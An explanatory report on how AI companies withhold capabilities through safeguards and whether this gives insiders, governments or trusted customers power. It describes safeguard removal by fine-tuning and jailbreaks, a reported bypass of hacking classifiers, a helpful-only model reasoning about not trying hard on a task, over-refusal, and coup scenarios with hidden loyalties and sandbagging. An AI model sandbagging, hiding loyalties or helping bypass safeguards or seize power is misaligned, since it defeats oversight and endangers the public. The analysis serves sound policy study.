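# Does it matter for the balance of power that AI safeguards withhold some capabilities from the public?

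## What safeguards withhold, and who can use the model without them

A large language model is an AI system that learns from enormous amounts of text and can then write, program, plan and carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies that build the strongest ones, such as Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of GPT), seldom offer the public everything their models can do. They add safeguards, measures that stop a model from helping with requests the company considers too dangerous, mostly in hacking and in parts of biology and chemistry. The company usually keeps a version without safeguards for itself and may give customers it trusts a version with fewer of them.

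People disagree about whether this arrangement shifts power. Some think the difference between the versions is too narrow to matter. Others think it gives a real advantage to company insiders, governments with privileged access, defenders a company picks, or anyone who manages to remove the safeguards. In this report, the withheld gap is the difference, in a given domain, between what the least restricted version of a model can do and what the public version will do. The definition uses "will" for the public version because that version often has abilities it does not use.

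### How one model becomes several products

Training starts with a long stage in which the company adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts text well. A second stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant and includes refusal training, which teaches it to decline certain requests. Refusal training also changes the weights, so anyone who copies them copies the refusals too.

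*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between training a model to refuse harmful requests and blocking them with a separate classifier when the company serves the model over the internet. The company can switch off the classifier, but it can't easily remove refusal training from finished weights. To have a version without that training, it has to save a snapshot from before the training or, if it trained for helpfulness and refusal together, build one specially. Such a version is usually called a helpful-only model, and companies mostly keep it in-house for research and testing.

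Even then, a company may only partly succeed in making a model helpful-only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the technical report that accompanied the models, describes a check on the helpful-only variant that Anthropic used for its weapons tests. In two transcripts, the variant's written reasoning showed an intention not to try too hard at evading the screening that DNA-synthesis firms apply to orders. In six more, the reasoning mentioned refusing as an option, but the variant still did the task. Anthropic thinks this had little effect on its results. Bowen and colleagues had noticed something similar at Meta, whose tests "without guardrails" still ran into refusals.

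A safety classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Fable 5's classifier for hacking has two stages. The first is a probe, a small detector that checks all traffic by reading the numbers passing through Fable 5 as it works. A second language model then reviews whatever the probe flags, and the classifier uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Neither stage changes Fable 5's weights.

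That makes a classifier easy to remove. Its owner can switch it off without retraining the model or making it less capable, though doing so carries risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A single flag, meant only for internal use, had turned off both blocking and logging. Roughly 50,000 contractors, vetted by outside vendors, had access to the platforms. They still faced any refusals trained into the model's weights.

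When safeguards block a request, Anthropic's software can pass it to an older, weaker model, which answers instead. This is called fallback. In Anthropic's own apps, it happens automatically and the user sees which model replied. Outside developers who connect their software to Fable 5 get a block and a stated reason by default, but can opt in to fallback.

When safeguards block a hacking request to Fable 5, the public version, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's hacking tests consistently triggered the classifiers, so the company concluded that Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such work. The safeguards therefore withhold the difference in hacking ability between the unrestricted model and Opus 4.8, which is itself a capable model. The fallback model can also change. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking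 behavior* reported that, by November 2026, the newest public version, Fable 5.2, still sent blocked hacking requests to Opus 4.8 but sent blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

A developer can also withhold a capability by limiting how much of it the model acquires in training. Anthropic did this with the 5.2 models, holding some skills that speed up AI research, such as improving language-model architectures, at about the level of its Opus 5.5 model. Switching off a classifier does not improve those skills, so trusted customers and ordinary subscribers get the same level of capability for that work.

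Everything so far applies to models that a company runs on computers it controls. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anybody can download, so users can run it without the classifier. They can also weaken its refusal training with fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that Bowen and colleagues list among the known ways of stripping safeguards. Safeguards on an open-weight model therefore withhold almost nothing from a technically able user.

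Users of a closed model have a cruder tool, the jailbreak, which is a way of prompting the model so that its safeguards fail. It doesn't change the model itself. Some jailbreaks work for only one task, while "universal" ones work for most tasks in a domain. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that breaking Fable 5's hacking safeguards was extremely difficult but possible.

### The worked example: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

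On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same new model to the general public as Claude Fable 5 and to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5. The two have identical weights but differ in which classifiers are running.

In its launch post, Anthropic listed three areas in which Fable 5 hands requests to Opus 4.8. The first is cybersecurity. The second is biology and chemistry, where earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, so at launch Fable 5 handed over most biology and chemistry requests, including ordinary research. The third is distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. The system card adds a fourth area, frontier AI development, such as building the pipelines for large training runs and designing AI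 chips. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback.

The obvious targets of the first two blocks are hackers and would-be poisoners, while the distillation and AI-development blocks hold back other AI developers. Anthropic's stated reason for holding back developers is that competitors might release similar abilities without similar safeguards, and it may well be right. Whatever the motive, these blocks also protect Anthropic's lead, which is relevant to the balance of power.

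The line inside cybersecurity is more intricate than "hacking is blocked". Anthropic explained it in a post after it had suspended and then restored access to Fable 5. The classifiers sort requests into four classes:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, other malware and sabotage of power or water systems, which give attackers much more than they give defenders. The classifiers aim to block all of these.
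- High-risk dual uses, which include penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission in order to find weaknesses) and writing exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in. Professionals do this work every day. Anthropic expects to block it until it has better ways of confirming who is asking.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly reachable systems. Anthropic means to allow many of these and still blocks a large fraction.
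- Benign uses, such as debugging, installing patches and analysing malware, which should go through.

Anthropic calls the blocked part of the third class a safety margin. The company sets the classifier to block requests that are probably fine so that fewer dangerous ones get through. This leads to over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests, and Anthropic conceded at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than ideal.

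Mythos 5 is the same refusal-trained model with the classifiers lifted only in a particular domain. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software, got it with the cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic planned a separate programme for selected biologists, who would get the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards off but the cybersecurity ones still on, so it would give them no more help with writing an exploit than it gives the public.

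Anthropic's tests support this. On a standard set of harmful requests covering sixteen policy areas and seven languages, Mythos 5 gave a harmless response 97.09% of the time and Fable 5 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. In a test of automated influence campaigns, testers directed two versions of Mythos 5 to run a network of fake accounts that would depress turnout for a candidate. The helpful-only version met an average of 67.1% of the 70 success criteria, while the fully trained version refused essentially from the first turn.

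Refusal training does not prevent all misuse. The same system card finds that Mythos 5 still has some tendency to cooperate with it, including in offensive hacking and weapons development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having more permissive safeguards, which is accurate, and in another as having none.

### Who gets which version

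| Version | Refusal training | Safety classifiers | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (Fable 5) | Yes | All on | Anyone |
| Trusted-access (Mythos 5) | Yes | Off in an approved domain | Vetted organisations and researchers |
| Helpful-only | No, or mostly not | Off | Some staff, recruited experts, outside evaluators |

The helpful-only tier exists because a company cannot measure how dangerous a model is if the model refuses dangerous requests. The September system card says that helpful-only versions arise during training and include no safeguards, and that outside evaluators may test a model with its harmlessness training, without it, or both ways. For Mythos 5, biological-defence specialists from Anthropic and the consultancy Deloitte tested a helpful-only snapshot, and five three-person teams used one in a trial to measure how much the model could help plan a biological catastrophe.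 For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also brought in its own STEM fellows.

Anthropic also uses helpful-only models for routine internal work. It built an automated attacker on a helpful-only Opus 4.7 to try to break Fable 5's safeguards, and it used a helpful-only Opus 4.8 for part of the behavioural audit.

Outside testers do not always handle such models well. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that four cases in which Claude models reached real outside systems all came from evaluations built by one third-party partner. Anthropic now makes partners meet requirements before they run pre-release models without safeguards.

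The middle tier is the trusted-access version, which is the same model with some safeguards lifted for vetted organisations only. This kind of access predates Mythos. Anthropic stated in its May 2025 safeguards plan that some users could already use models whose output the classifiers did not restrict. The company has since formalised these exceptions, and by November 2026 an organisation could apply through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program.

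The three-tier picture leaves out customers who use Mythos indirectly. Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and proposes repairs, runs on Mythos, and every Claude Enterprise customer can use it without joining a verification programme. Because these customers can use the unrestricted model only to find and repair flaws in their code, they have much less than full access to Mythos, though much more than the public has.

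OpenAI started a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. OpenAI says that in the version built around GPT-5.5, verified defenders get fewer refusals from the classifiers, while requests that could enable real-world harm stay restricted. This resembles Mythos 5, but at the top tier OpenAI changes the model itself. When it added tiers in April, the highest came with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse legitimate security work less often and to do more of it. Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, follows the same pattern. According to SecurityBrief UK, individuals who want the most permissive models must turn on extra account security, while organisations can instead attest that they use phishing-resistant sign-in methods.

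The two companies also differed over how many users to admit. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's attempt to spread its tools widely among verified defenders with Anthropic's choice of only about 40 organisations for Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. The gap has since narrowed, as Anthropic has opened applications. The number of people with a trusted-access version still matters, because exclusive access means that one person, company or state can use a capability that others cannot. A tier with thousands of members, some of whom compete with each other, is exclusive only in a weak sense.

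### Stronger models that nobody outside can use

Discussions of what AI companies "keep for themselves" often confuse the gap that safeguards create with the gap between a company's best released model and its best unreleased one. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 discussed an internal system under the label Model 2. According to thezvi's summary of that document, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but not as large a jump as Mythos Preview had been. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not intend to release it. Models that are meant for release are also available internally first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that Mythos Preview was available within Anthropic for at least six weeks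 before the company announced it.

An unreleased model is better in every domain, including accounting, chip design and hacking, and its owner's lead over customers shrinks with the next release. The gap created by safeguards covers only the blocked domains and lasts as long as the company keeps the blocks in place. Removing every safeguard from Fable 5 would not give the public a model as capable as Model 2, and releasing Model 2 with Fable's classifiers would leave the public about where it was on exploits. An employee with a helpful-only snapshot of an unreleased model has both advantages, so an argument about insiders should make clear which one it depends on.

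### A test for when the gap confers power

To judge the competing views it helps to have one yardstick. The following test is this report's own device and has no standing in the literature. An actor's advantage from an unrestricted model, in a given domain, depends on:

(a) how much the domain matters for power;

(b) how far the unrestricted model is ahead of the best alternative open to the actor's rival, which may be another company's model or an open-weight one;

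(c) how long that lead lasts.

The parts combine more by multiplication than by addition. Even an enormous lead is worth nothing if the domain is unimportant or if the lead disappears before anyone can use it.

Part (b) is where most of the confusion arises. The natural comparison is between the unrestricted version and the public version of the same model, because that is the comparison a system card prints. But a rival does not have to use the public version. Suppose a company's unrestricted model completes 80 out of 100 hacking tasks and its public version completes 10. The withheld gap is 70 tasks. If a rival can rent some other firm's model that completes 75, the company's advantage over that rival is 5 tasks, and the 70 is a fact about the company's product line. (The figures are invented.)

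Some rivals cannot use even the public version, because the company will not serve them or because they will not risk sending their secrets to a foreign firm's servers. If their best alternative is weaker than the public version, the withheld gap understates the advantage over them.

Safety researchers already reason this way when they speak of uplift, which is how much better someone does at a task with the model than with the best alternative they already have. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks includes this comparison. The same post on Fable 5's safeguards gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell at that time, when by assumption no other tool could, would score as serious, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner detects it. Anthropic applies the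 same principle when deciding what to block, and it most wants to stop vulnerability-finding that other widely available models cannot do.

As a starting list for part (a), Anthropic's system cards name energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as fields in which very fast progress could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. This list only partly overlaps with the fields covered by Fable 5's classifiers. Frontier AI development is on both. Energy and robotics have no classifiers of their own, so in those fields the public already has roughly what insiders have, at least from the same model. The importance of a field also depends on who is using the model, since faster drug design is worth a great deal to a pharmaceutical company but not much to an army.

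The length of time that matters for part (c) should depend on the user. Three weeks of exclusive access will hardly help a firm that wants to win customers, but an intelligence service may need only a few days inside a foreign ministry's network, and it keeps what it copies after the lead ends. A lead can end because rivals catch up or because the company loosens its own safeguards, as Anthropic did within three months of launching Fable 5, when it let every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities.

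## The case that the gap is too narrow to matter

Nobody seems to have published this case as a whole. Most of the numbers come from Anthropic, and the theory comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who were responding to people who expect superintelligence and were not writing about safeguards. Anthropic would reject the conclusion, at least for misuse, because it says it blocks some capabilities on the grounds that the unrestricted model could give attackers substantial help.

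On this view, safeguards interrupt a few per cent of what people do with the model, and the people interrupted still get help from a capable substitute. The number of blocks has fallen with each release. Countries and companies become powerful mainly by using general skills such as coding, analysis and research, which the public version has almost in full.

### Most of the model is public

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the more than 95% of sessions that involve no fallback. The two versions also cost the same. A law firm drafting contracts with Fable 5 therefore has the same tool, at the same price, as a bank that Anthropic has admitted to its programme for defenders.

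One benchmark gives some support to this. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September launch post for the next version, includes scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model completes coding tasks on its own. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on scored 55.8%, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 52.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%. On this one test, the safeguards lowered the public model's score by about five points, but it was still the best model in the comparison that anyone could use.

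Anthropic estimated at launch that the restrictions on AI development would affect even less of the traffic, about 0.03%, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, as reported by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). These restrictions at first invisibly made Fable 5 less effective rather than switching to another model, so the fallback figure did not include them. The news article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic later dropped the secrecy and now visibly refuses such requests or sends them to a weaker model.

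The classifiers also replaced the much more exclusive arrangement for Mythos Preview, which left the public without access to a model of this class from April to June 2026. Anthropic says waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Releasing it with broad blocks left a smaller gap between insiders and everyone else than waiting would have.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic took it from early data, and it counts a two-minute question and a day of programming as one session each. People also stop bringing work to a model that won't do it. A virologist who tried Fable 5 in June, kept getting answers from Opus 4.8 and went back to using Opus directly would have dropped out of the count. The figure therefore shows how rarely people who kept using Fable 5 were blocked, but it is little guide to how much legitimate work the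 blocks prevented.

### What a blocked user gets instead

The fallback model for biology questions has improved since launch, with Opus 5 replacing Opus 4.8 by August 2026. In Anthropic's September comparison, Opus 5 outscored Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench (52.3% against 42.0%) and on GDPval-AA, a test of professional knowledge work (1,824 points against 1,723). Fable 5 ran with its safeguards on, which probably lowered its scores. Even so, someone whose biology question Fable 5 passed to Opus 5 got an answer from a model about as good for general purposes.

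A good fallback model makes blocks less annoying, but it closes the gap only if it is good at the blocked task. In biology, the fallback is deliberately weaker. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's level of biological ability and so cannot help a malicious user as much.

The gap is sometimes too narrow to matter. After Anthropic received a report of a way around Fable 5's hacking safeguards, it checked whether other models could match what the technique had produced. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the incident down, and this was one borderline case, but it is a clear example of a safeguard blocking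 something that anyone could get elsewhere. For harder attacks, other models are much less adequate substitutes, given that Anthropic described Mythos 5 at launch as the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity.

### Fewer blocks with each release

Anthropic has loosened the safeguards three times since launch. The August and September figures below come from its own posts, and Help Net Security reported the November ones.

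| Change | Reported reduction | What Fable still hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 update, August 2026 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Virology, toxicology, molecular design |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | About 60% fewer hacking interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Penetration testing, writing exploits, scanning compiled programs for flaws |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 (60% fewer in hacking, 40% in biology) | Penetration testing, writing exploits, most biology research |

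If these reductions compound, a user of Fable 5.2 encounters about a sixth as many hacking-related blocks as a user did at launch (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) and about a tenth as many biology-related blocks (0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09). Both figures are rough because Anthropic measured the reductions on different mixes of products.

The withheld gap has not shrunk by the same proportions. In September Anthropic described the 85% more narrowly than it had in August, as a fall in blocks on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. According to the August post, staff rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, spelled out the harmless uses in detail, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught dual-use research. The gains went to people asking about lab results, symptoms or biology homework. Anthropic said in the same post that Fable 5 was not yet usable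 for professional biology research or drug development.

Most of the reduction came from correcting mistakes. The clear exception is the search for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5.1 opened to everyone. As Anthropic corrects the remaining mistakes, the requests it most wants to stop will make up a growing share of the blocks. Someone who thinks the gap is unimportant therefore needs a reason other than the number of blocks to think those requests are unimportant.

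### Power through wide use

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a possible reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal but took decades to do it. A September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, breaks the process into stages. After developers improve a model, someone has to turn it into a useful product, and people have to learn to use it. Finally, organisations and sometimes laws have to change before the benefits arrive in full. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model removes few of them.

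In May 2025, in *AGI is not a milestone*, they applied this idea, usually called diffusion, to rivalry between states. They argued that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) would gain no lasting advantage over the rest, because knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly. In their view, a country's advantage depends on how well it puts AI to use. At the time they thought Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind American ones, and that America's real advantage lay in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training.

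The political scientist Jeffrey Ding provides historical support for this case. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Ding argued in 2024 that past technological revolutions favoured the country whose institutions could spread a technology through its economy, whether or not that country had pioneered it. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country has electricity today. Alexander thinks the same would follow for AI if it were an ordinary transformative technology but, as a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, does not expect it to be one.

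If a lead of several months across all of AI matters less than training a workforce, the lead that safeguards create, which is confined to exploits and virology, should add little to national wealth. Differences in adoption are also far larger than any that classifiers create. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI tools, against fewer than 10% in many poorer economies. Even in the United States, reported use runs from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. A country that wanted AI to strengthen its economy would gain more by getting farmers and builders to use the public version than by seeking the unrestricted one.

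Narayanan and Kapoor have held to the theory as models have improved. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation devoted to it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI is transformative but expect human and organisational change to be a bigger limit on the pace than the models are.

Critics mostly dispute the claim that AI spreads slowly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Americans have taken up AI faster than they took up the internet. Future systems might also solve the practical problems that delay their own adoption. These points seriously challenge Narayanan and Kapoor, but they do less to weaken the case that the gap is narrow, because if AI spreads quickly, users of the public version get its benefits sooner.

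A different criticism does weaken this case. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop and become capable enough to overcome the bottlenecks. If that is right, the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic's restrictions on AI development affected at launch could matter more than all the other traffic.

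The most damaging point comes from Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, who say in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. Their argument about misuse rests instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability and how well society can prepare. The essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of the labour market but rejects their relative calm about hacking and biological risks. Their own 2025 guide allows that someone can coherently hold both positions. Diffusion therefore explains why the public version matters so much for prosperity, but it does not show that the withheld part is harmless, because in hacking and biological weapons a small group can act without waiting for the rest of the economy.

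### A small share of use, a large share of power

Even if a perfect count showed that safeguards block only a small share of sessions, that would not prove that the blocked uses matter little for power. Work on nuclear weapons is a tiny share of any country's economy, but nobody would judge its importance by that share. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI is a different kind of technology, but they grant that the bomb had an immediate effect, helping to end the Second World War quickly and bringing in a new world order.

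The problem is worse for safeguards than for an activity chosen at random, because Anthropic chooses what to block by how dangerous it is. Suppose classifiers interrupt 5 sessions in 100, four of them harmless ones stopped by mistake. If the fifth matters 200 times as much to a state's power as an ordinary session, it matters about twice as much as the other 99 combined. Nobody knows the true multiplier, and the 95% figure doesn't help estimate it.

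Defenders of the narrow-gap view can reasonably reply that a tool confers power only if its owner can use it to control somebody else. Kapoor and Narayanan define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly and power as the ability to change the environment, which depends on far more than the model. They were writing about AI systems escaping human control, but the distinction applies equally well to people who own such systems.

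Nuclear weapons are unusually easy to turn into power. A government can test one in public and threaten to use it, and its rival can do little to cancel the threat. A secret way into a computer network works poorly as a threat, because revealing it lets the victim fix the flaw. It is better suited to theft and surprise attacks, but the attacker still needs people who know which network to enter and what to do with the contents. Whether hacking ability turns into power therefore depends on what an attacker can achieve in practice with the unrestricted model.

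Existing weapons also limit how much power a state can gain from an advantage in AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear-armed states. If he is right, a state with a much narrower advantage in hacking still could not safely dictate terms to a nuclear rival. Fearon adds that the technology could put weapons of mass destruction into more hands and help people undermine social cohesion. Someone who used it that way might greatly weaken a rival without gaining control over anyone.

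Requiring control is also too strict a test. A government that reads another's negotiating position before a trade summit gains at the other's expense without taking control of it, as does a company that steals a competitor's chip designs. Nuclear deterrence does little to prevent either.

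## The case that the gap empowers company insiders

Some employees of an AI company can use its models without safeguards, and its executives decide who else gets that access. The gravest fear is that a small group of these insiders could stage a coup, illegally taking over a state. Nuclear deterrence would not help, because the target would be the insiders' own government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute for AI strategy, makes this case in the most detail.

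Their report, published in April 2025, is about AI far more capable than any that existed then. It covers systems that outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and that a company can run in millions of copies. They thought such systems were probable enough within five or ten years to be worth preparing for. They did not think an employee with a helpful-only model could overthrow a government in 2025.

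### How access could narrow to a few people

Anyone who wants to seize power in a country today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, many of whom may refuse. Forethought describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that openly obey them. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others then rely on. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to capabilities that help them seize power.

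Safeguards affect exclusive access more directly than the other two dangers, and exclusive access makes those two worse. A chief executive with sole access to the best AI for AI research could use it to plant a hidden loyalty that nobody else had the tools to find.

On this view, exclusive access will come about gradually. In 2025 many employees could use helpful-only models, and the public got a more restricted version some months later. As models become more dangerous, companies will keep the worst capabilities from the public for a long time and will probably limit what their own staff can do as well. But a chief executive has enormous power over the company and could demand to be exempt from these limits and from monitoring, arguing that this would make them more productive or reduce legal liability. A head of state could demand the same on grounds of national security. Meanwhile, AI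 will take over the research, so fewer employees will need a powerful model for their jobs. Eventually, only a handful of people will be able to use the models without the safeguards that restrict the public, customers and most staff.

Outsiders might not notice the gap. When the report appeared, companies had no duty to disclose what their internal models could do, and a model with a hidden loyalty could follow an instruction to do badly on tests.

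With that kind of access, the insiders could design weapons without human engineers who might blow the whistle, or hack robots an army had deployed. They could also use the AI as a political adviser. They might not need much force. The report cites coups that succeeded with 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and only ten in Ghana.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a small group can succeed in a coup. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so plotters have to convince the army that they have already won, traditionally by capturing a radio station. Someone with far better hacking ability than everyone else could spread that message through the army's own communication channels.

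Most of the insiders' advantage comes from having a better model than anyone outside the company. Having it without refusals adds to that advantage, since a model trained to refuse might not help with a coup. In Anthropic's influence-campaign test, for example, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 was the only one that would run the fake accounts. Refusals therefore protect the public from insiders as well as from hackers, but only if insiders have to use the version that refuses.

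Events have made the hacking route in particular more vivid. Mythos can find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own, and some readers of the report now regard an attack on military systems as a near-term threat. But this route also requires an army that has widely deployed fully autonomous weapons, and no improvement in Mythos can provide that. For now, a small group with a superb hacking model could disrupt a government at a bad moment, which is serious but far short of ruling the country.

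### Why one actor is the worst case

Forethought presents a matrix of who can use a dangerous capability, with two risks to weigh for each answer. One is the risk of a coup. The other is proliferation risk, the danger that terrorists or foreign adversaries get hold of the capability. In simplified form, the reasoning runs like this:

| Who can use the capability | Coup risk | Proliferation risk |
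|---|---|---|
| No one | Low, if insiders cannot get around the guardrails | Lowest |
| One actor | Highest | Low |
| Several trusted actors who monitor each other | Much lower | Somewhat higher |
| Everyone | Low, because opponents have it too | Highest |

The worst case for coups is when only one actor has a capability, because nobody else has the means to resist. If a government's security staff have the same hacking ability as the plotters, they can find the same security holes and close them first. The paper also warns that a capability withheld from everyone can easily become available to just one actor. A company creates this worst case if it blocks a capability for everyone and lets its chief executive switch the block off.

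They recommend different access for different capabilities. They would give the public access to strategic planning capabilities wherever possible, and give hacking ability first to people who defend critical systems and later to others. Employees and auditors should share the ability to do AI research, so that no one can hide an AI system's loyalties from them. Several government bodies should monitor weapons development.

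Anthropic's practice partly fits the matrix. Fable gives the public nearly all of the model's general analysis and planning, and defenders got the hacking ability first. Biology fits less well, because a plague would be of little use to someone who wants to take over a country and govern it. Letting more people use a model for dangerous virology would therefore add a lot of proliferation risk and remove little coup risk.

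Sharing access among several people is also less reassuring if they have the same interests. Five directors who all owe their seats to the founder may act as one. The paper's list of people who should share access seems meant to address this, since it includes both branches of government, politicians from every major party, outside auditors and officials of trusted foreign governments.

### Delaying release widens the gap

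By 2026 the argument had moved from future superhuman systems to models that companies were holding back. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the blog AI Futures Notes from about June, argues that well-meant delays can increase the risk of a takeover by an AI, whether it has goals of its own or acts for a few people.

In this argument, a company builds an AI capable of taking over by first using a model internally to do AI research and help build a stronger successor. If the internal model has bad goals or serves only a few people, it can pass those goals or loyalties on to the successor. The decisive mistake would then have happened months before the company tests the successor for public release, so a check at that point comes too late. The check also makes the public, outside researchers and other institutions wait to learn what AI can do and to use it themselves.

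The post's main example is the first version of Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released to the public four months later. The author would have released it soon after training. Anthropic instead gave it to selected partners, which the author thinks misses most of the benefit of a public release, because a few dozen organisations cannot find out what a model can do as well as the general public can. Laws may also widen the gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before they release a frontier model, and the author worries that such rules delay release more than internal use.

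The post recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use. If a model can do most or all of AI research by itself, the post says the company should release it before using it for that research. This would reverse the current order, in which insiders get every model first.

The post concedes that once a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, delaying its release probably reduces misuse for weeks or months. Over one to five years, it finds the effect unclear, because defenders also learn from having the model. In the long run, it considers delay likely to be harmful. It also rates the catastrophic risk from Mythos-level models as quite low, which makes early release easier to justify for Mythos than it will be for its successors.

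The post argues against delay but leaves room for narrow safeguards. It suggests refusals can reduce biological risks without hurting defenders much. It also says the biggest drawback of public release may be that rivals use the model to speed up their own AI research, and that blocks like those Anthropic has started using might reduce that. Someone who accepts the whole argument could therefore prefer Fable 5, with all its blocks, to waiting another four months.

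### Deciding who else may use the model

People at Anthropic can gain power from Mythos without using it themselves, because the company controls who else can use it. When Anthropic chose its first Glasswing partners, it decided who could search their own software for vulnerabilities with an exceptionally strong hacking model and who had to wait. Critics complain that this made Anthropic an unelected gatekeeper that chose by its own criteria and did not have to justify its choices to anyone.

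The complaint has more force outside the United States. An American company would see firms whose products Americans rely on as the obvious defenders, and the partners included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase. A citizen of a smaller country might think their own government's cybersecurity agency had a better claim to access. If Anthropic wanted to admit agencies too, it would have to decide which governments were democratic enough, when to cut off an ally that was becoming a dictatorship, and whom to help when two factions each claimed to be a country's government. Companies have no special competence to answer such questions, and American companies that took sides in other countries' politics in the past have a poor record.

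People who decide who may use a capability gain leverage over everyone who wants access. This differs from the power of using the capability, which produces a result such as a list of flaws in a rival's network. A startup might offer the people who control access equity in return for early use, or a minister might hint that a regulation could be softened. Neither favour would appear in logs of what people do with the model, because both happen outside it.

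The gatekeeper's leverage depends on whether the people it turns away can go elsewhere. A bank that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI's programme for verified defenders, and if OpenAI's model is nearly as good, the bank loses little. Anthropic probably had the most leverage in April 2026, before it opened applications. That leverage did not last long in that form, but it could return with any model that is well ahead of its rivals.

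The remedy in Forethought's report, having several trusted actors share dangerous capabilities, does not solve the problem, because someone has to decide whom to trust. Critics of Glasswing want an independent, democratically accountable body to set the criteria, so that no single company has the final say. That would transfer the leverage to public officials, which is an improvement if courts and legislatures can check how they use it.

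### When a company keeps the whole model

Until November 2026, the public eventually got most of each new model. That became less certain when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the announcement in a hostile account of his proposals. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment.

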